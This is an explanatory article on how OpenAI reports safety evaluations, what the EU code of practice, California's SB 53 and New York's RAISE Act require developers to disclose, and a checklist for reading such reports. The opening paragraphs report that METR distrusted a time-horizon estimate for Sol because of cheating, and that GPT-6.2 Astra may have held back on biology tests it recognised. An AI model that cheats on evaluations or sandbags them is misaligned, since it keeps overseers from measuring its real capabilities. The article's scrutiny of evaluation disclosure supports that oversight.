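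A developer's summary may leave out what matters most. OpenAI mentions that METR did not trust its own time-horizon estimate for Sol because of cheating, but doesn't say how widely the estimate ranged. METR also concluded only that Sol was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which can't establish OpenAI's stronger claim that Sol was below High.

Outside testers may also disagree with the developer. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress, but Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio's results were mixed. Thezvi suspects that the model held back because it recognised the tests. The scores alone can't confirm this, because differences in tasks, prompts or budgets could produce the same disagreement. That is a reason to publish the settings for outside tests as well.

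### What the law requires developers to disclose

The fullest disclosure rules apply to reports that the public doesn't see. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human results and across different settings. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An adequate explanation would have to cover the number of runs, *k* and the compute budget, although the code doesn't prescribe values for them.

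The public is entitled to much less. A signatory publishes a summary of the report where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive material. The AI Office could therefore know the cut-off and run count for a test like OpenAI's 41 bugs when the public does not.

California's SB 53 puts more emphasis on publication. A large developer must publish its safety framework, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary could comply without giving run counts, token budgets or error bars. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false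 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could in principle cover reporting a score without disclosing a test setting that reverses its meaning.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it lets the public see which thresholds a company has adopted, but it does not set a standard format for the scores the company compares with them.

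### A checklist for reading a safety report

The checklist applies to the text of OpenAI's July and September reports. Some numbers missing from the text may appear in charts, where readers can only estimate them.

| Question | What OpenAI discloses | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What does the score have to prove? | The capability levels in words, and why each test is relevant | The number of attempts and the budget of the attacker that most scores represent |
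| Which success rate, and what *k*? | Pass@1, pass@4, cons@32 or best of five for many tests | *k* for the 63 hacking challenges |
| How many runs per task? | Three for CVE-Bench, five for ExploitBench | Runs for the 41 bugs, and for the tests that ruled out Critical for Sol |
| What was the budget? | Curves by tokens or reasoning effort; hours and subagents for the browser and kernel attacks | Tokens and cost for the longest tests |
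| Which tasks? | Number of tasks, how OpenAI chose the hacking challenges, and that it skipped six of CVE-Bench's 40 | Which six, and whether they were unusually hard |
| Who marked the answers? | Grading rules, some faults found, and scores with and without refusals | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
| Where is the cut-off? | Numbers and their origin for biology | Numbers for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
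| How uncertain is the result? | The size of most test sets, which allows a rough calculation | Intervals for OpenAI's own capability scores |
| What decides a mixed result? | How many biology tests crossed, and that a committee weighs the evidence | How many crossings are enough, and what would have changed the decision |
| Did the older model take the same test? | New scores for older models on many benchmarks | GPT-5.6 Sol's result under the conditions of Astra's browser attack |
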